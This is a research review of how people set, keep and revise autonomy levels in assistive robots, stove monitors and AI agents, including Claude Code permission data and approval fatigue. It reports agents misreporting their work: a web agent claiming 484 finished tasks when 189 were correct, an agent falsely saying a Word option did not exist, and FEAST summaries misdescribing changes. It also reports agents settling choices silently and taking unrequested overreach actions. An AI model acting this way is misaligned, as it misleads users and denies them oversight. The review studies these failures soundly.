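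These results support letting people choose the level, even under stress. But the stress came from noise, and the participants had several hours of training and could understand the options. Someone with delirium may be unable to choose as these operators did. None of the research described here compared the two kinds of control in an assistive device used by the people it is meant for.

### When is automatic change worth having?

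The main argument for automatic change is that it requires no effort from people when they have the least to spare. Mihailidis and colleagues argue that a prompting system can't reasonably rely on people with dementia or overworked caregivers to press buttons. Someone whose arms tire during dinner may also find it tiring to open a menu and ask for more help. An adaptable system can fail these people if it waits for them to make a choice and they never do.

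When a system changes its own level, however, the person may not know what it will do next, as with the prompts to use soap on clean hands. The system's inference may also be wrong, and the people it misleads may be those who comply most readily. Even a correct inference takes a decision away from the person. An estimate of low awareness isn't a finding about legal capacity, and Hoey and colleagues stress that COACH's estimate of dementia isn't a clinical estimate.

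How much a system's mistakes matter depends on what it is changing. COACH could only talk, show a video or call someone, so its many mistakes caused irritation, confusion and some extra work for the caregiver. The same error rate would be unacceptable in a system that locked a stove or moved a fork near someone's face. It therefore makes sense to let a system adjust the timing and detail of its prompts long before letting it change what it may do without asking.

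One compromise is for the system to propose a change and leave the decision to the person. A stove monitor could tell the resident that she hasn't answered the last six reminders, and ask whether it should start switching the stove off after ten minutes. It should ask in the morning if that is when she thinks most clearly, and keep the current setting if she doesn't answer. This approach suits needs that change over weeks, but it works badly when they change suddenly, because the question then arrives when she is least able to answer it.

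Limits set in advance are better suited to sudden changes. A person who uses a robot arm might normally choose a maximum robot share of 0.3 and let the system vary it between 0.2 and 0.45. On a tiring evening, the arm could help more without anyone opening a menu. Because the share stays below 0.5, she could still usually override the robot by steering against it. The system should change the share slowly and between movements, so that the arm doesn't suddenly feel different halfway to her mouth. It should also show the current value, or she may blame herself for a movement the robot made.

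Limits reduce the harm from a wrong inference but don't make the inference more accurate, and a range from 0 to 1 wouldn't reduce the harm at all. A household that is unsure how wide to make the range could start with a narrow one, or let the system increase its help automatically but ask before keeping the increase. The stove monitor, for example, could shorten its delay from fifteen minutes to five on an evening when the resident ignores two reminders, then go back to fifteen the next day unless she agrees to the change.

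## Do people change the settings after installation?

There is little evidence on this question, and the results of the two most direct studies seem to conflict. In one, people in a laboratory mostly left a dial for robot assistance at or near its starting position. In the other, a man with quadriplegia checked his feeding robot's settings before every meal at home. But the studies differ in almost every other way, including how much the right setting mattered.

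### A dial that started in the middle

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni gave 24 people a joystick for steering a robot arm and a dial for setting the robot's share of control. Participants could turn the dial at any time, and a screen showed its current value. They came from the general population, and more than four in five were 30 or younger. The researchers warn that the findings don't carry over directly to disabled people who use assistive devices.

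People had fewer reasons to complain about this arm than about most. Its target was always the object they had to pick up, so it never steered towards the wrong one. It also moved only while the person was using the joystick, which controlled its speed. At a setting of 1, the robot controlled the direction, but the person could still stop the arm by letting go.

Each person did eight trials, four picking up a water bottle and four picking up a golf ball on a tee. The dial started at 0.5 every time. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of trials.

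| Result | Trials (of 192) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average setting at or near 0.5 | 103 | 53.6% |
| Average setting around 1 | 39 | 20.3% |
| Setting of 0 | 9 | 4.7% |
| No change during the trial | 128 | 66.7% |
| Change large enough to notice | 30 | 15.6% |

The last two rows cover only what happened during a trial. Participants could also turn the dial beforehand, so "no change during the trial" doesn't mean they left it at the default. Even if all 103 trials near 0.5 were among the 128 without a change, the person must have chosen a different setting before starting in the other 25. Together with the 64 trials in which the setting changed during the task, this means people moved the dial in at least 89 of the 192 trials, or 46%.

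The 15.6% figure for noticeable changes is probably too low, because it could easily leave out people who corrected the dial soon after starting. In a separate test, most participants could tell two levels of assistance apart if they differed by 0.2, but not if they differed by 0.1. Collier and colleagues therefore counted a change as noticeable if the setting's standard deviation within the trial reached 0.1. A single step of 0.2 reaches that threshold only if it comes exactly halfway through the trial. If it comes after a tenth of the trial, the standard deviation is 0.06, and the step would have to be about 0.33 to count.

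It is harder to explain why so many trials stayed near 0.5. Collier and colleagues chose 0.5 as the default to avoid favouring either manual control or full autonomy, and they acknowledge that it may have influenced people. They also suspect that using the dial while steering took too much attention. But 0.5 was also the middle of the scale, and some people choose the middle even without a default, as many of the wheelchair users at the Düsseldorf trade fair did. Starting half the participants at 0.2 and half at 0.8 would have helped to separate these explanations. If both groups had moved to about 0.5, they probably wanted the middle, but if they had stayed near 0.2 and 0.8, the starting value mostly determined their settings.

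The 192 trials also came from only 24 people, and the paper doesn't break the settings down by person. Five people who nearly always wanted full assistance could account for all 39 trials around 1, and 13 who rarely touched the dial could account for the 103 near the middle. Someone who wanted full assistance had to choose it eight times, whereas a device at home would normally remember the choice.

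Participants' sense of agency fell as the robot's share of control rose. They rated four statements about whether they had caused and controlled the arm's movement, at shares of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. All four ratings declined, and the differences were clearest in the middle of the range. Higher ratings went with longer, less efficient paths (correlation 0.52), which Collier and colleagues interpret as a possible trade-off between agency and performance. At high shares, some people still took a nearly ideal path and gave a rating above neutral.

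Raising the robot's share of the steering shortens the path and lowers the rating of control, so path length and rating would be correlated even if steering inefficiently didn't make people feel in control. The calculation also treats 120 ratings as independent, although each person gave five. More importantly, the researchers chose the share in this part of the study and didn't tell participants what it was. People who set the robot's share to 0.75 themselves may feel differently about an arm that does most of the steering.

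### Ten meals at home

The feeding robot in Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues' *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025) had far more settings. A 43-year-old man with a C2 spinal cord injury used it at home for ten meals over five days, controlling it through a web app with a mouth joystick. In the app, he could change the three positions where the arm paused (above the plate, at rest and in front of his face), how close to his mouth it stopped, and how fast it moved near his mouth.

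The app also has three optional *auto-continue* settings, which are off by default. With all three off, the robot waits for a command after picking up food, before moving to the mouth and before moving away again. A meal of 20 bites therefore takes 60 confirmations. Each one is an action by consent, and each auto-continue setting removes one of them:

- **After picking up food.** A camera-based detector estimates the probability that there is food on the fork. If this stays at 0.75 or higher for three seconds, the robot moves towards the user's face. If it stays at 0.25 or lower, the robot goes back to the plate. Otherwise it waits for the user.
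- **Before moving to the mouth.** The robot continues once it detects a face at the expected distance.
- **Before moving away.** The robot leaves once the fork appears to be empty. If the camera can't see the fork well enough, it waits, because the user's mouth may still be on it.

The first setting uses two thresholds, like those in the stove monitor's rule for acting, asking or waiting. Users can turn auto-continue on and off, but they can't choose the thresholds in the app's settings menu.

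In an earlier part of the study, with five other people who had motor impairments, problems arose both when the robot waited for a command and when it continued automatically. One woman forgot that she had to tap a button after eating and left the fork at her mouth for about a minute while she talked. A man who used voice control couldn't give commands while chewing, which took him around 30 seconds a bite, so the robot had to wait. When he sent the arm back from his mouth with auto-continue on, it returned to his face. The researchers fixed that bug before the next participant's meal.

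At home, the user began all ten meals by checking his saved positions against that day's arrangement. He alternated between days in bed and days in his wheelchair, and the plate, laptop and lighting changed too. He adjusted the resting position until the arm stayed well clear of his computer, and the position in front of his face until the robot could reliably detect his face. Once, when reflections from his forehead interfered with the detection, a caregiver put a cap on him. He called the choice of settings "the sweet spot" because he didn't have to type in code. But when the researchers discussed letting him edit the robot's map of nearby obstacles, he wanted that part fully automated and said the thought of editing it "makes my head hurt".

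He also changed how much the robot did during a meal. When it couldn't find a safe path to the food, he sometimes moved the arm himself and then let the robot pick up the bite. At other times he let it position the fork above the food, paused it and did the rest. If face detection failed, he steered the fork to his mouth himself. This took many movements, so he changed the arm's resting position until turning a single joint brought the fork there. In six of the ten meals, the robot brought at least 80% of bites to his mouth by itself, and in five it picked up at least 80% by itself.

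These changes show that a person will repeatedly adjust an assistive robot when a wrong setting keeps him from eating comfortably. They are weaker evidence of how much autonomy he would choose if everything worked, because most of them adapted the robot to a new position or worked around a failure. Nanavati and colleagues don't report how often he used auto-continue at home.

He was also an unusual user, because he had helped design the system and is an author of the paper. Researchers set up the robot, cut the food and monitored the software at every meal. They recommend that researchers not be present during longer trials, because their presence affects how people use the robot. Another user might not know that the resting position can change, and a caregiver in a hurry might not wait while the user tests it. The man expected his caregivers to offer to feed him instead if the set-up took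 too long, and he thought that would be reasonable.

### Why longer records are hard to find

A limited search found no long-term logs of autonomy settings from wheelchairs, care robots or smart homes. Such logs may exist, especially at companies whose devices connect to an app, but published home studies tend to be short and small.

Grice and Kemp gave a man with severe quadriplegia free use of a two-armed robot in his home for seven days. Like the user of the feeding robot, he had helped to develop the system, and he had worked with the researchers on assistive robots for years. The robot had only low-level autonomy, such as using touch sensors to grasp an object. He had no highly autonomous mode to switch to, so even a complete log of which movements he controlled and when would not show whether he would have kept a more autonomous setting.

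Shared-control wheelchairs offer more levels to choose from, but research on them has had other aims. *An Analysis of Human-Robot Information Streams to Inform Dynamic Autonomy Allocation* (2021) describes an exploratory study in which people could change how much an autonomous wheelchair assisted them. The researchers were looking for signals a system could use to determine when to change the level, and they didn't track people's choices over months of ordinary use.

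*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that relatively few robotic manipulation systems have gone into homes for repeated use. Wheelchair-mounted arms such as the Kinova Jaco are an exception that many people have adopted. Their owners would be good to ask about settings, since they have had time to learn the controls and tire of a bad default.

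Records from hearing aids, thermostats or cars with driver assistance would also be a closer comparison for care devices than a few laboratory trials, because people can use these products for years. But a log alone would not show why a setting stayed the same. If a thermostat stays at 20 degrees all winter, the household may like that temperature or may never have found the menu.

### What users of a coding tool did

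Some of the most detailed figures on people changing a machine's permissions come from software. In Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI model edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it originally asked for approval before each of these actions, much like a stove monitor set to "ask before switching off". Users could permanently approve a type of action or turn the questions off.

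New users let the tool work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. These figures come from a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that new users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the tool work and step in when something goes wrong.

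The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, includes the company's caveat that part of the shift may reflect users who had wanted more independence and fewer questions from the product all along, and only later changed the default.

The rise could also happen without anyone changing a setting. Suppose 100 people start using the tool, and 20 always let it act without asking. If 50 of the other 80 quit because the questions annoy them, the share who let it act without asking rises from 20% to 40%, or 20 of the remaining 50 users. Logs from assistive devices would have the same problem. If residents who dislike a monitor's setting unplug it, only homes where the setting was tolerable continue to supply data.

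Other figures show more directly that people changed their settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking, and 62% had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

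Users may change a default, especially if it constantly interrupts them. The "don't ask again" option appears in the prompt itself, so an annoyed user can change the rule with one click. Changing it back is harder because a tool that has stopped asking no longer reminds the user to reconsider. The number of people who have ever allowed an action doesn't show how many later changed their minds. A similar button on a stove monitor could lead many residents to allow automatic shut-offs and very few to withdraw that permission, even if some regretted it.

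People can also leave a setting alone and gradually stop using the control it gives them. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission questions. The approval rate alone doesn't show inattention, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But in a controlled study, Anthropic had a research vendor show 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier questions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue".

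The testers worked in a supplied environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the result suggests that people can keep a system set to "ask first" while giving less and less thought to their answers. A resident who has said yes to dozens of harmless questions from a stove monitor may say yes to the next one without listening.

How quickly this would happen at home is unknown. Anthropic reports elsewhere that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and they may face dozens or hundreds of permission questions a day. A monitor that asks five questions a month would take ten months to reach 50. Programmers also choose to use a coding tool and usually know how to find its settings, which can't be assumed of a person with dementia whose son has installed a monitor. All the figures come from Anthropic, which sells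 the tool and published most of them to explain why it was changing the default.

From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans were to start in "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews actions instead of the user approving each one. Anyone who had pinned a different default would keep it. This change could test how much a default matters. If most new users keep auto mode, whereas most earlier users kept manual approval, the starting value probably influenced both groups. Anthropic announced the change a week before it took effect, so the announcement has no data on how many people switched back. The comparison would also need care, because the tool and its typical users changed during the same period.

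### Four reasons a setting stays put

A person may leave a setting unchanged for at least four reasons: it suits them, they don't know about it, changing it is too much trouble, or they aren't allowed to change it. If a stove monitor's delay had stayed at 15 minutes for two years, for example, the log would look the same in all four cases.

A resident who never changes the delay may like it as it is. If she cooks quick meals, the monitor rarely interrupts her and she has no reason to open the menu, so it would be wrong to count her as passive. But a delay that suited her in the first year may not suit her in the second, and the log wouldn't show when that changed.

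A person may also not know that the setting exists. Nanavati and colleagues didn't teach their five first-time users how to steer the arm manually or use most of the customisation features, because their co-designer with quadriplegia had told them that people concentrate on a device's main functions at first. That is sensible for one meal, but if a stove monitor's installer does the same and never returns, the resident may never learn about the other settings. Nygård and colleagues' audit of case files found that stove timers were tailored inconsistently, which would fit this explanation but doesn't establish it.

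Even someone who knows about a setting may have a good reason not to change it. A change is worth making if

benefit each time × number of times it helps > cost of changing the setting.

Suppose the monitor's delay is too short, and each interruption causes the resident 1 point of trouble. Getting the delay changed causes 10, because she has to ring her son and explain what she wants. If the monitor interrupts her twice a week, the change saves her as much trouble as it caused after five weeks. If she needs a longer delay only on the one evening when she makes stock, she saves 1 point but takes on 20, because the delay has to be lengthened and then restored. She would reasonably leave it alone, although the setting is wrong that evening.

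This may partly explain why the two robot studies differed. In the laboratory, the dial returned to 0.5 after each object, so turning it helped with only one, and participants knew that speed didn't matter. At home, a badly chosen position could spoil a whole meal. Researchers also did much of the robot's setup, which left its user more time to adjust it.

Changing a setting takes effort now for a benefit that comes later, so people may postpone even a change that is clearly worthwhile. They may also take the default as advice. A resident who sees a delay of 15 minutes might assume that a fire officer or occupational therapist recommended it, when the manufacturer just chose a round number. She then keeps the default partly because she trusts it, and making the menu easier to reach wouldn't change that trust.

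Finally, the person may have no authority over the setting, or the control may not exist. One participant in the feeding study had trouble with soft strawberries and wanted the robot to pierce them differently. He couldn't change this himself, so the researchers restarted the software with another movement. At home, without researchers, he would have had to put up with it. The man who used the robot at home wanted the fork to approach from below his eyes, but no available setting allowed this.

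Some software also limits which settings users can change. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a test of five commercial AI agents, found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. In Codex, users could turn automatic review on or off for the whole session but not for individual tools. Claude Cowork didn't carry permissions over to new sessions, so users had to grant them again. Anthropic also lets company administrators fix a default for everyone or disable auto mode.

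The reasons people leave a setting unchanged can combine, especially if several people share control. Suppose a resident knows that her stove shuts off too early but can't open the app, while her son can open it but doesn't know that her soup keeps going cold. Neither changes the shutoff delay. An interviewer who spoke only to the son would conclude that the delay suits the household, and one who spoke only to the mother would conclude that she isn't allowed to change it. The mother and son might be able to fix the problem just by talking to each other.

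Participants in the laboratory study knew about the dial, had practised with it and could turn it freely. When they left it at 0.5, the setting may have suited them, turning the dial may have been too much trouble, or they may have followed the default. The study can't show how often people leave settings alone because they don't know about them or can't reach them, and those may well be the more common reasons in care.

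### A study that could tell the reasons apart

A manufacturer of connected stove monitors could run a trial in 400 homes. Once someone had checked that shut-off delays of 15 and 30 minutes were both safe for a household, its monitor would start with one of the two, chosen at random. Before the residents learned the setting, a researcher would ask them how long they wanted the monitor to wait. Over the next six months, the monitors would record each change to the delay and who made it.

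The trial would include only homes where a relative holds the account and the resident can't yet change the delay. The researchers would remove different barriers in five groups of 80 homes.

| Group | Resident learns about the delay | A helper will change it on request | Resident may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual arrangement | No | No | No |
| No barriers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge missing | No | Yes | Yes |
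| Help missing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Permission missing | Yes | Yes | No |

In the "knowledge missing" group, residents would get full rights over the account and the number of a general helpline, but nobody would tell them about the delay. In the "permission missing" group, the relative would still have to approve each change.

Removing all the barriers but one works better than removing one at a time. If residents learned about the delay but still couldn't change it, the log would show no difference, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that knowledge doesn't matter. Suppose 40% of residents with no barriers change the delay, but only 20% of those who don't know about it do. Lack of knowledge alone would then stop about a fifth of residents from changing it. With 80 homes in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. A university team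 with 50 homes would do better to study only one barrier.

The lack of barriers doesn't explain why some residents in the "no barriers" group leave the delay unchanged. If a resident asked for about 15 minutes at the start and has 15, the setting probably suits her. If she asked for 25, knows that she has 15 and could change it with one phone call, she may not care much about the difference, or she may trust the starting value more than her own estimate. An interview could help establish which reason applies.

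The random starting values would show how strongly the default influences people once the other barriers are removed. The two halves of the "no barriers" group start with delays of 15 and 30 minutes. If their averages after six months are 20 and 24 minutes, about a quarter of the original gap remains, and the residents have mostly moved towards what they want. If the averages are still 15 and 30, the default determines the delay even among people who know about the setting and can change it easily.

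The researchers would also need to record signs that a setting doesn't fit. A resident who cancels five shut-offs a week but never changes the delay is clearly not satisfied with it. The same is true of someone who sets an egg timer and relights the burner every 15 minutes, as one person did in James and Clark's review. The researchers should ask residents with dementia about their preferred delay more than once, at a time of day when they are thinking clearly, because both the answer and the right delay may change within six months. They should also visit every home where the monitor has gone offline, since some residents may have unplugged it because of a bad setting.

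## How can a setting be made easier to state, test and revise?

A resident who knows about a setting and is allowed to change it still has to express what she wants in a form the device can use. She then has to check whether the change did what she meant, and reverse it if it didn't. Researchers have made the most progress on stating settings and the least on revising them.

### Four ways to express the same wish

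Suppose the resident wants her stove monitor to leave her alone while she makes stock. She could express this in at least four ways.

| Method | What it costs her | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One slider: she turns "help" down from 7 to 4 | One choice | Whether 4 means a longer delay or no shut-off, and what happens when she fries |
| A level per task: "remind" for simmering, "switch off" for frying | One choice for each task | How the monitor tells simmering from frying |
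| Demonstration: she makes stock several times and marks each occasion as fine | Several examples, plus some counterexamples | Whether the low heat, the pot or the time of day made it fine |
| Ordinary language: "Don't switch off my stock" | One sentence | Whether she means tonight or always, and whether she still wants reminders |

Older voice assistants accepted only fixed phrases, although ordinary language seems the easiest way to state a setting. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes how older adults' conversational speech caused errors. Care partners of people with mild cognitive impairment tended to take over the work rather than keep teaching them the commands.

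People can use looser wording with language models. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, ten participants found it less tiring, physically and mentally, to comment on a robot in their own words than to fill in questionnaires or compare pairs of options. The software turned their comments into decision trees that a person can read. But less effort doesn't guarantee that the robot ends up with the right setting. The best evidence on whether it does comes from a feeding robot.

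### From a sentence to a change in the robot

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that can feed someone, offer a drink through a straw and bring a cloth to their mouth. Two care recipients helped design it and co-authored the paper. One has multiple sclerosis and leans forward for each bite. The other has a spinal cord injury and needs the robot to place food inside his mouth.

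The team first showed videos of the robot to these two and 19 other care recipients, aged 20 to 62, and discussed what each would need from it. Their wishes and needs conflicted. One wanted the robot to move as fast as possible, while another, who has a tracheostomy (a breathing opening in the neck), has to eat slowly. One wanted it to choose bites by itself when eating with others, but another felt out of control when waiting for something to happen after pressing a switch. Participants also expected their wishes to change with their energy during the day and as their conditions progressed.

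The researchers sorted the requests into 46 types. By their own count, FEAST meets 36 of them, and the feeding robot that Nanavati and colleagues tested at home meets 17. Some of the 46 types concern hardware, such as drinking and detachable forks, so language explains only part of the difference. The home-tested robot also let users switch between saved settings for different places, while FEAST users needed an experimenter to load them.

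FEAST stores each skill as a *behaviour tree*, a branching plan of steps and conditions with some adjustable values. For picking up food, these include the speed (low, medium or high), the wait before continuing automatically (5 to 100 seconds) and whether to ask for confirmation. A spoken or typed request goes through four stages:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, translates it into specific changes to the trees.
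2. Conventional software checks that the steps and values exist. If they don't, the model tries again, up to three times.
3. The software compares each change with fixed safety limits, then applies or rejects it.
4. The model writes a short summary for the user.

For example, "Bring everything as close to my mouth as possible" set the stopping distance to 0.07, presumably metres, for all three tools. Users can also ask why the robot did something or what it would do in another situation. The model generates answers from the current trees and a log of recent events.

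A request can add only a pause, a retraction or a wait for a gesture, and the arm can retract only from positions the team has tested. Other values must stay within their ranges. Users can't ask the robot to turn off its collision monitoring or emergency stops, or to ignore a failed sensor.

These limits block dangerous values, but a permitted value can still be wrong for a particular person. Someone who has to eat slowly might want a personal maximum speed, below the general limit, that a hurried carer couldn't raise. Some limits were also too strict. The user with multiple sclerosis needed the food closer than 7 cm, and an experimenter lowered the limit to 6 cm. The same user set a countdown to 100 seconds during a meal with company, found it stressful, and planned to set it "much longer" next time. If the 5-to-100 range also covers that countdown, FEAST would reject a longer setting, although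 a longer wait before the next bite is hardly dangerous.

### What went wrong at the table

Each of the two users ate three evaluation meals at home, one alone, one in front of the television and one in company. They finished their food or ate until they were full. The robot picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts and brought it to the mouth in 70 of 76. Experimenters intervened 18 times, mostly for hardware faults and a web page that stopped responding, and answered 20 questions. Two other meals ended early and are not among the six. One stopped because the arm fell, possibly after a voltage drop, and the team ran more safety tests before continuing.

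Jenamani and colleagues classed only one of the 18 interventions as a personalisation problem. That count leaves out misunderstandings that users corrected by rephrasing their requests. The table shows some of these from the published logs. The last two rows come from an occupational therapist who tested the robot in ten scenarios of their own.

| Request | What the system did |
|---|---|
| Feed me as fast as you can | Sped up drinking and wiping, but not feeding |
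| Use a button to finish a sip | Applied the button to food and wiping too |
| Stop showing confirmation pages (typed or heard as "top") | Turned confirmation on |
| Bring food without waiting for my signal | Twice reported success but still waited for an open mouth |
| Bring the cloth within 3 cm | Refused, because this was outside the safety limits |

Setting up the button for sips took five requests and two questions. The user succeeded only by stating separately what should happen for food, drinks and wiping. A human carer would probably have understood the first request.

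The researchers see this as evidence that explanations help people correct mistakes, and in this case they did. But the same language model writes the explanations, so they can be wrong too. When the user with the spinal cord injury asked the robot not to dip apple in ketchup, the summary described lighter dipping for apples only, although FEAST had a single dipping depth for all foods. The robot was dipping the apple because he had selected ketchup by mistake, and the change didn't fix that.

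It would be safer to generate the summary from the stored values, for example "Dipping depth for all foods: 1 cm, previously 3 cm". Users could then see that the change also affected their chicken. Models newer than GPT-4o would probably misread fewer requests, but "be quiet" could still apply to one meal or to every meal, so the system would have to guess or prompt the user to choose.

Both users reported a low workload, averaging 22 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 100. They had worked with the researchers since 2022 and had a training meal first, so a newcomer might find it harder. The therapist was new to the system and preferred the personalised robot in all ten scenarios, but didn't depend on a robot to eat.

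### Teaching by example

FEAST also lets users demonstrate a new gesture. The user records three to five examples of the gesture and three to five movements that shouldn't count, then adds a name and a description. The language model writes a detector, and the user can test it with the robot arm near their face but no utensil in the gripper.

The user with the spinal cord injury taught the robot to wait until his mouth had been open for five seconds, so that talking at the table wouldn't trigger a drink. FEAST reported 83.33% accuracy for this gesture. If the robot measured accuracy on his own recordings, that figure must mean five right out of six, which is a small test on the same examples used to build the detector.

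In a separate comparison across eight gestures, personalised detectors scored 0.90 on a measure that combines missed and false detections, and unpersonalised ones scored 0.63. But the three people who performed the gestures had no mobility limitations and wore restraints to imitate them. Teaching a detector to recognise an open mouth is also easier than teaching a robot a rule about when it may act, because that rule has to fit situations the user never demonstrated. In an earlier survey, young adults expected to feel more in control of a robot they had taught than of one the manufacturer had programmed, but feeling in control wouldn't show that the robot had learned the right rule.

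### Choosing controls by trying them

In *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots*, Ranganeni, Ponto and Cakmak (2023) let people choose how to steer a robot, but not how much it did by itself. Ten people with motor impairments and 13 without used the internet to operate the robot in a real kitchen. They could make it move for two seconds per click, move while they held a button, or start and stop with separate clicks. For driving, they could also choose between buttons and a path drawn on the camera image. Participants tried each option before choosing, then did the tasks with both their own settings and the defaults.

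No combination suited everyone. Two-second steps were the default for most controls, but none of the participants with motor impairments chose them, because repeated clicking was tiring. Some of the other participants chose them because they were afraid of damaging the robot. One man couldn't hold a button down with his head-operated controls, so he couldn't use the default for the drawn path.

Custom settings generally made driving faster. With the arm, most participants with motor impairments were faster on their second attempt whichever settings they used, so practice probably mattered more than the settings. Two of the 13 participants without impairments failed the final task with their own settings, though everyone completed it with the defaults. People can evidently choose settings that don't help them, at least after a short trial.

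Several participants wanted different settings within one task, such as small steps for grasping and continuous movement for driving. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) reports that the team later took the interface into one user's home for several week-long deployments. Longer use like this could show whether people keep switching settings or settle on a compromise.

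### When should the agent stop and ask?

A menu can't cover every choice that comes up during a task. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with software agents that operate websites for blind and low-vision people. When asked to add the cheapest sparkling water to a basket, an ordinary agent picked one of several equally priced flavours without mentioning the others.

In a one-week field study, four blind or low-vision people gave an agent 576 feasible tasks. The agent reported finishing 484, but only 189 were correct. Another 182 involved a choice or missing detail that the agent had settled by itself. According to the interviews, participants hadn't realised in 95% of such situations that several valid options existed, so they couldn't veto the agent's choice.

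Morae, the agent that Peng and colleagues then built, checks for unclear preferences at every step. If it finds one, it gathers enough information to describe the options, then pauses and offers them in a form that works with a screen reader. In a test of 256 tasks, it paused correctly in about 70% of those that needed it. About 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong moment. Half of the test tasks needed a pause, compared with about a third of the feasible tasks in the field study, so everyday users would probably see a higher share of unnecessary pauses.

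Ten other blind or low-vision participants compared Morae with two agents, including OpenAI's Operator.

| Average result | Morae | Operator | Basic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Time per task, in seconds | 129 | 87 | 56 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, even though it was slower. One was comfortable letting the agent continue alone but thought others might want more pauses, and suggested letting each person choose. Peng and colleagues propose doing this with an adjustable threshold, with more pauses for payments than for scrolling, but they haven't built or tested it.

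*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) goes further towards a user setting. Users can rate how burdensome it is for them to read a question, answer it and receive the wrong help. Someone who reads easily but types slowly could raise only the rating for answering. As with the stove thresholds, a higher rating might lead the agent to drop questions and also to act without asking. The tests used simulated users, so they don't show whether people can choose sensible ratings.

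Plain rules are easier to understand but may not protect people well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds, who were not recruited for having a disability. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

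That group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. Its rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of a group that approved actions one at a time. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but setting them took up most of the time this saved. Yan compared whole designs, so the results don't show which feature weakened protection. But a rule set to "ask" postpones the decision until a time when the user may know less about the action than they need to answer.

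### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

**Trying a setting before keeping it** has the most support. Before using the robot, the man with the head-operated controls could find out that he couldn't hold a button, and FEAST users could test a gesture without a fork near their face. Neither study compared people who tried settings first with people who didn't. A short trial also misses problems that appear only in real use, such as the stress of a countdown at a meal with company. A stove monitor could apply a new delay for one week and then prompt the resident to decide whether to keep it, but this is only a proposal.

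**Scheduled reviews** are also a proposal in this field, since none of the studies described here tested them. FEAST's participants said their needs would change over time, which is a good reason to hold reviews. A review could go through real occasions, as the family did when they talked on the morning after the soup, and an early one would make sense if the resident had just come home from hospital.

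**Prompts after repeated overrides** are also a proposal, and meals with FEAST show how they could go wrong. Users sometimes overrode the robot's choice of food because its camera had missed something, not because of their preferences. One user kept changing the dipping depth because potato wedges needed more sauce than chicken, so repeatedly offering to make the latest depth permanent would have been annoying. After three cancelled shut-offs, a stove monitor should therefore ask what was wrong before it suggests a longer delay.

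Some researchers want software to infer the broader rule. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) aims to predict people's choices about sharing data from their answers to hypothetical scenarios. Yan describes another system that turns one decision into a general rule, but tests with simulated users showed that the rule may not fit a later case. It is safer for software to suggest a rule that the person can edit than to apply one without telling them.

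**Carer changes could also expire**, as in the earlier suggestion that a daughter's stricter stove setting lapse overnight, but none of these studies tested this. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission*, most commercial agents let users edit or revoke permissions they have granted, but few research systems do. Expiry shouldn't apply to every change made by someone else. It suits restrictions added by a carer better than adjustments that make the device usable. If FEAST had reverted from 6 cm to 7 cm overnight, the user who needed the 6 cm limit would have been unable to reach their food at breakfast.

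**A readable record of actions the user didn't ask for** has indirect support. In the Morae field study, the agent's action history seldom showed accurately whether a task had succeeded, so even a complete log can mislead. Morae added sounds for each action and an optional check of the result by a second model. Participants rated their awareness of results at 6.4 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for Operator, but these were self-reports and several features had changed at once.

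Checking a record can also be harder for the people who need it most. *Position* (2026), a paper on agents for blind and low-vision people, argues that these users often can't easily verify an agent's work. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a three-week diary study, eight blind people gave a computer agent 1,258 commands, and it completed 52.5% of them. The agent once wrongly reported that Word had no option for custom margins. A user wrongly told that a privacy or confirmation setting didn't exist might reasonably stop looking for it.

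The record should stick to what the device measured, as the note about the soup does. For a shopping agent, it could list the item bought, the equally cheap alternatives and a way to undo the purchase while that is still possible. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that an agent's actions often change a page before the user can inspect the result. Because a record of a purchase or deletion comes after the action, it can't replace asking the user first.
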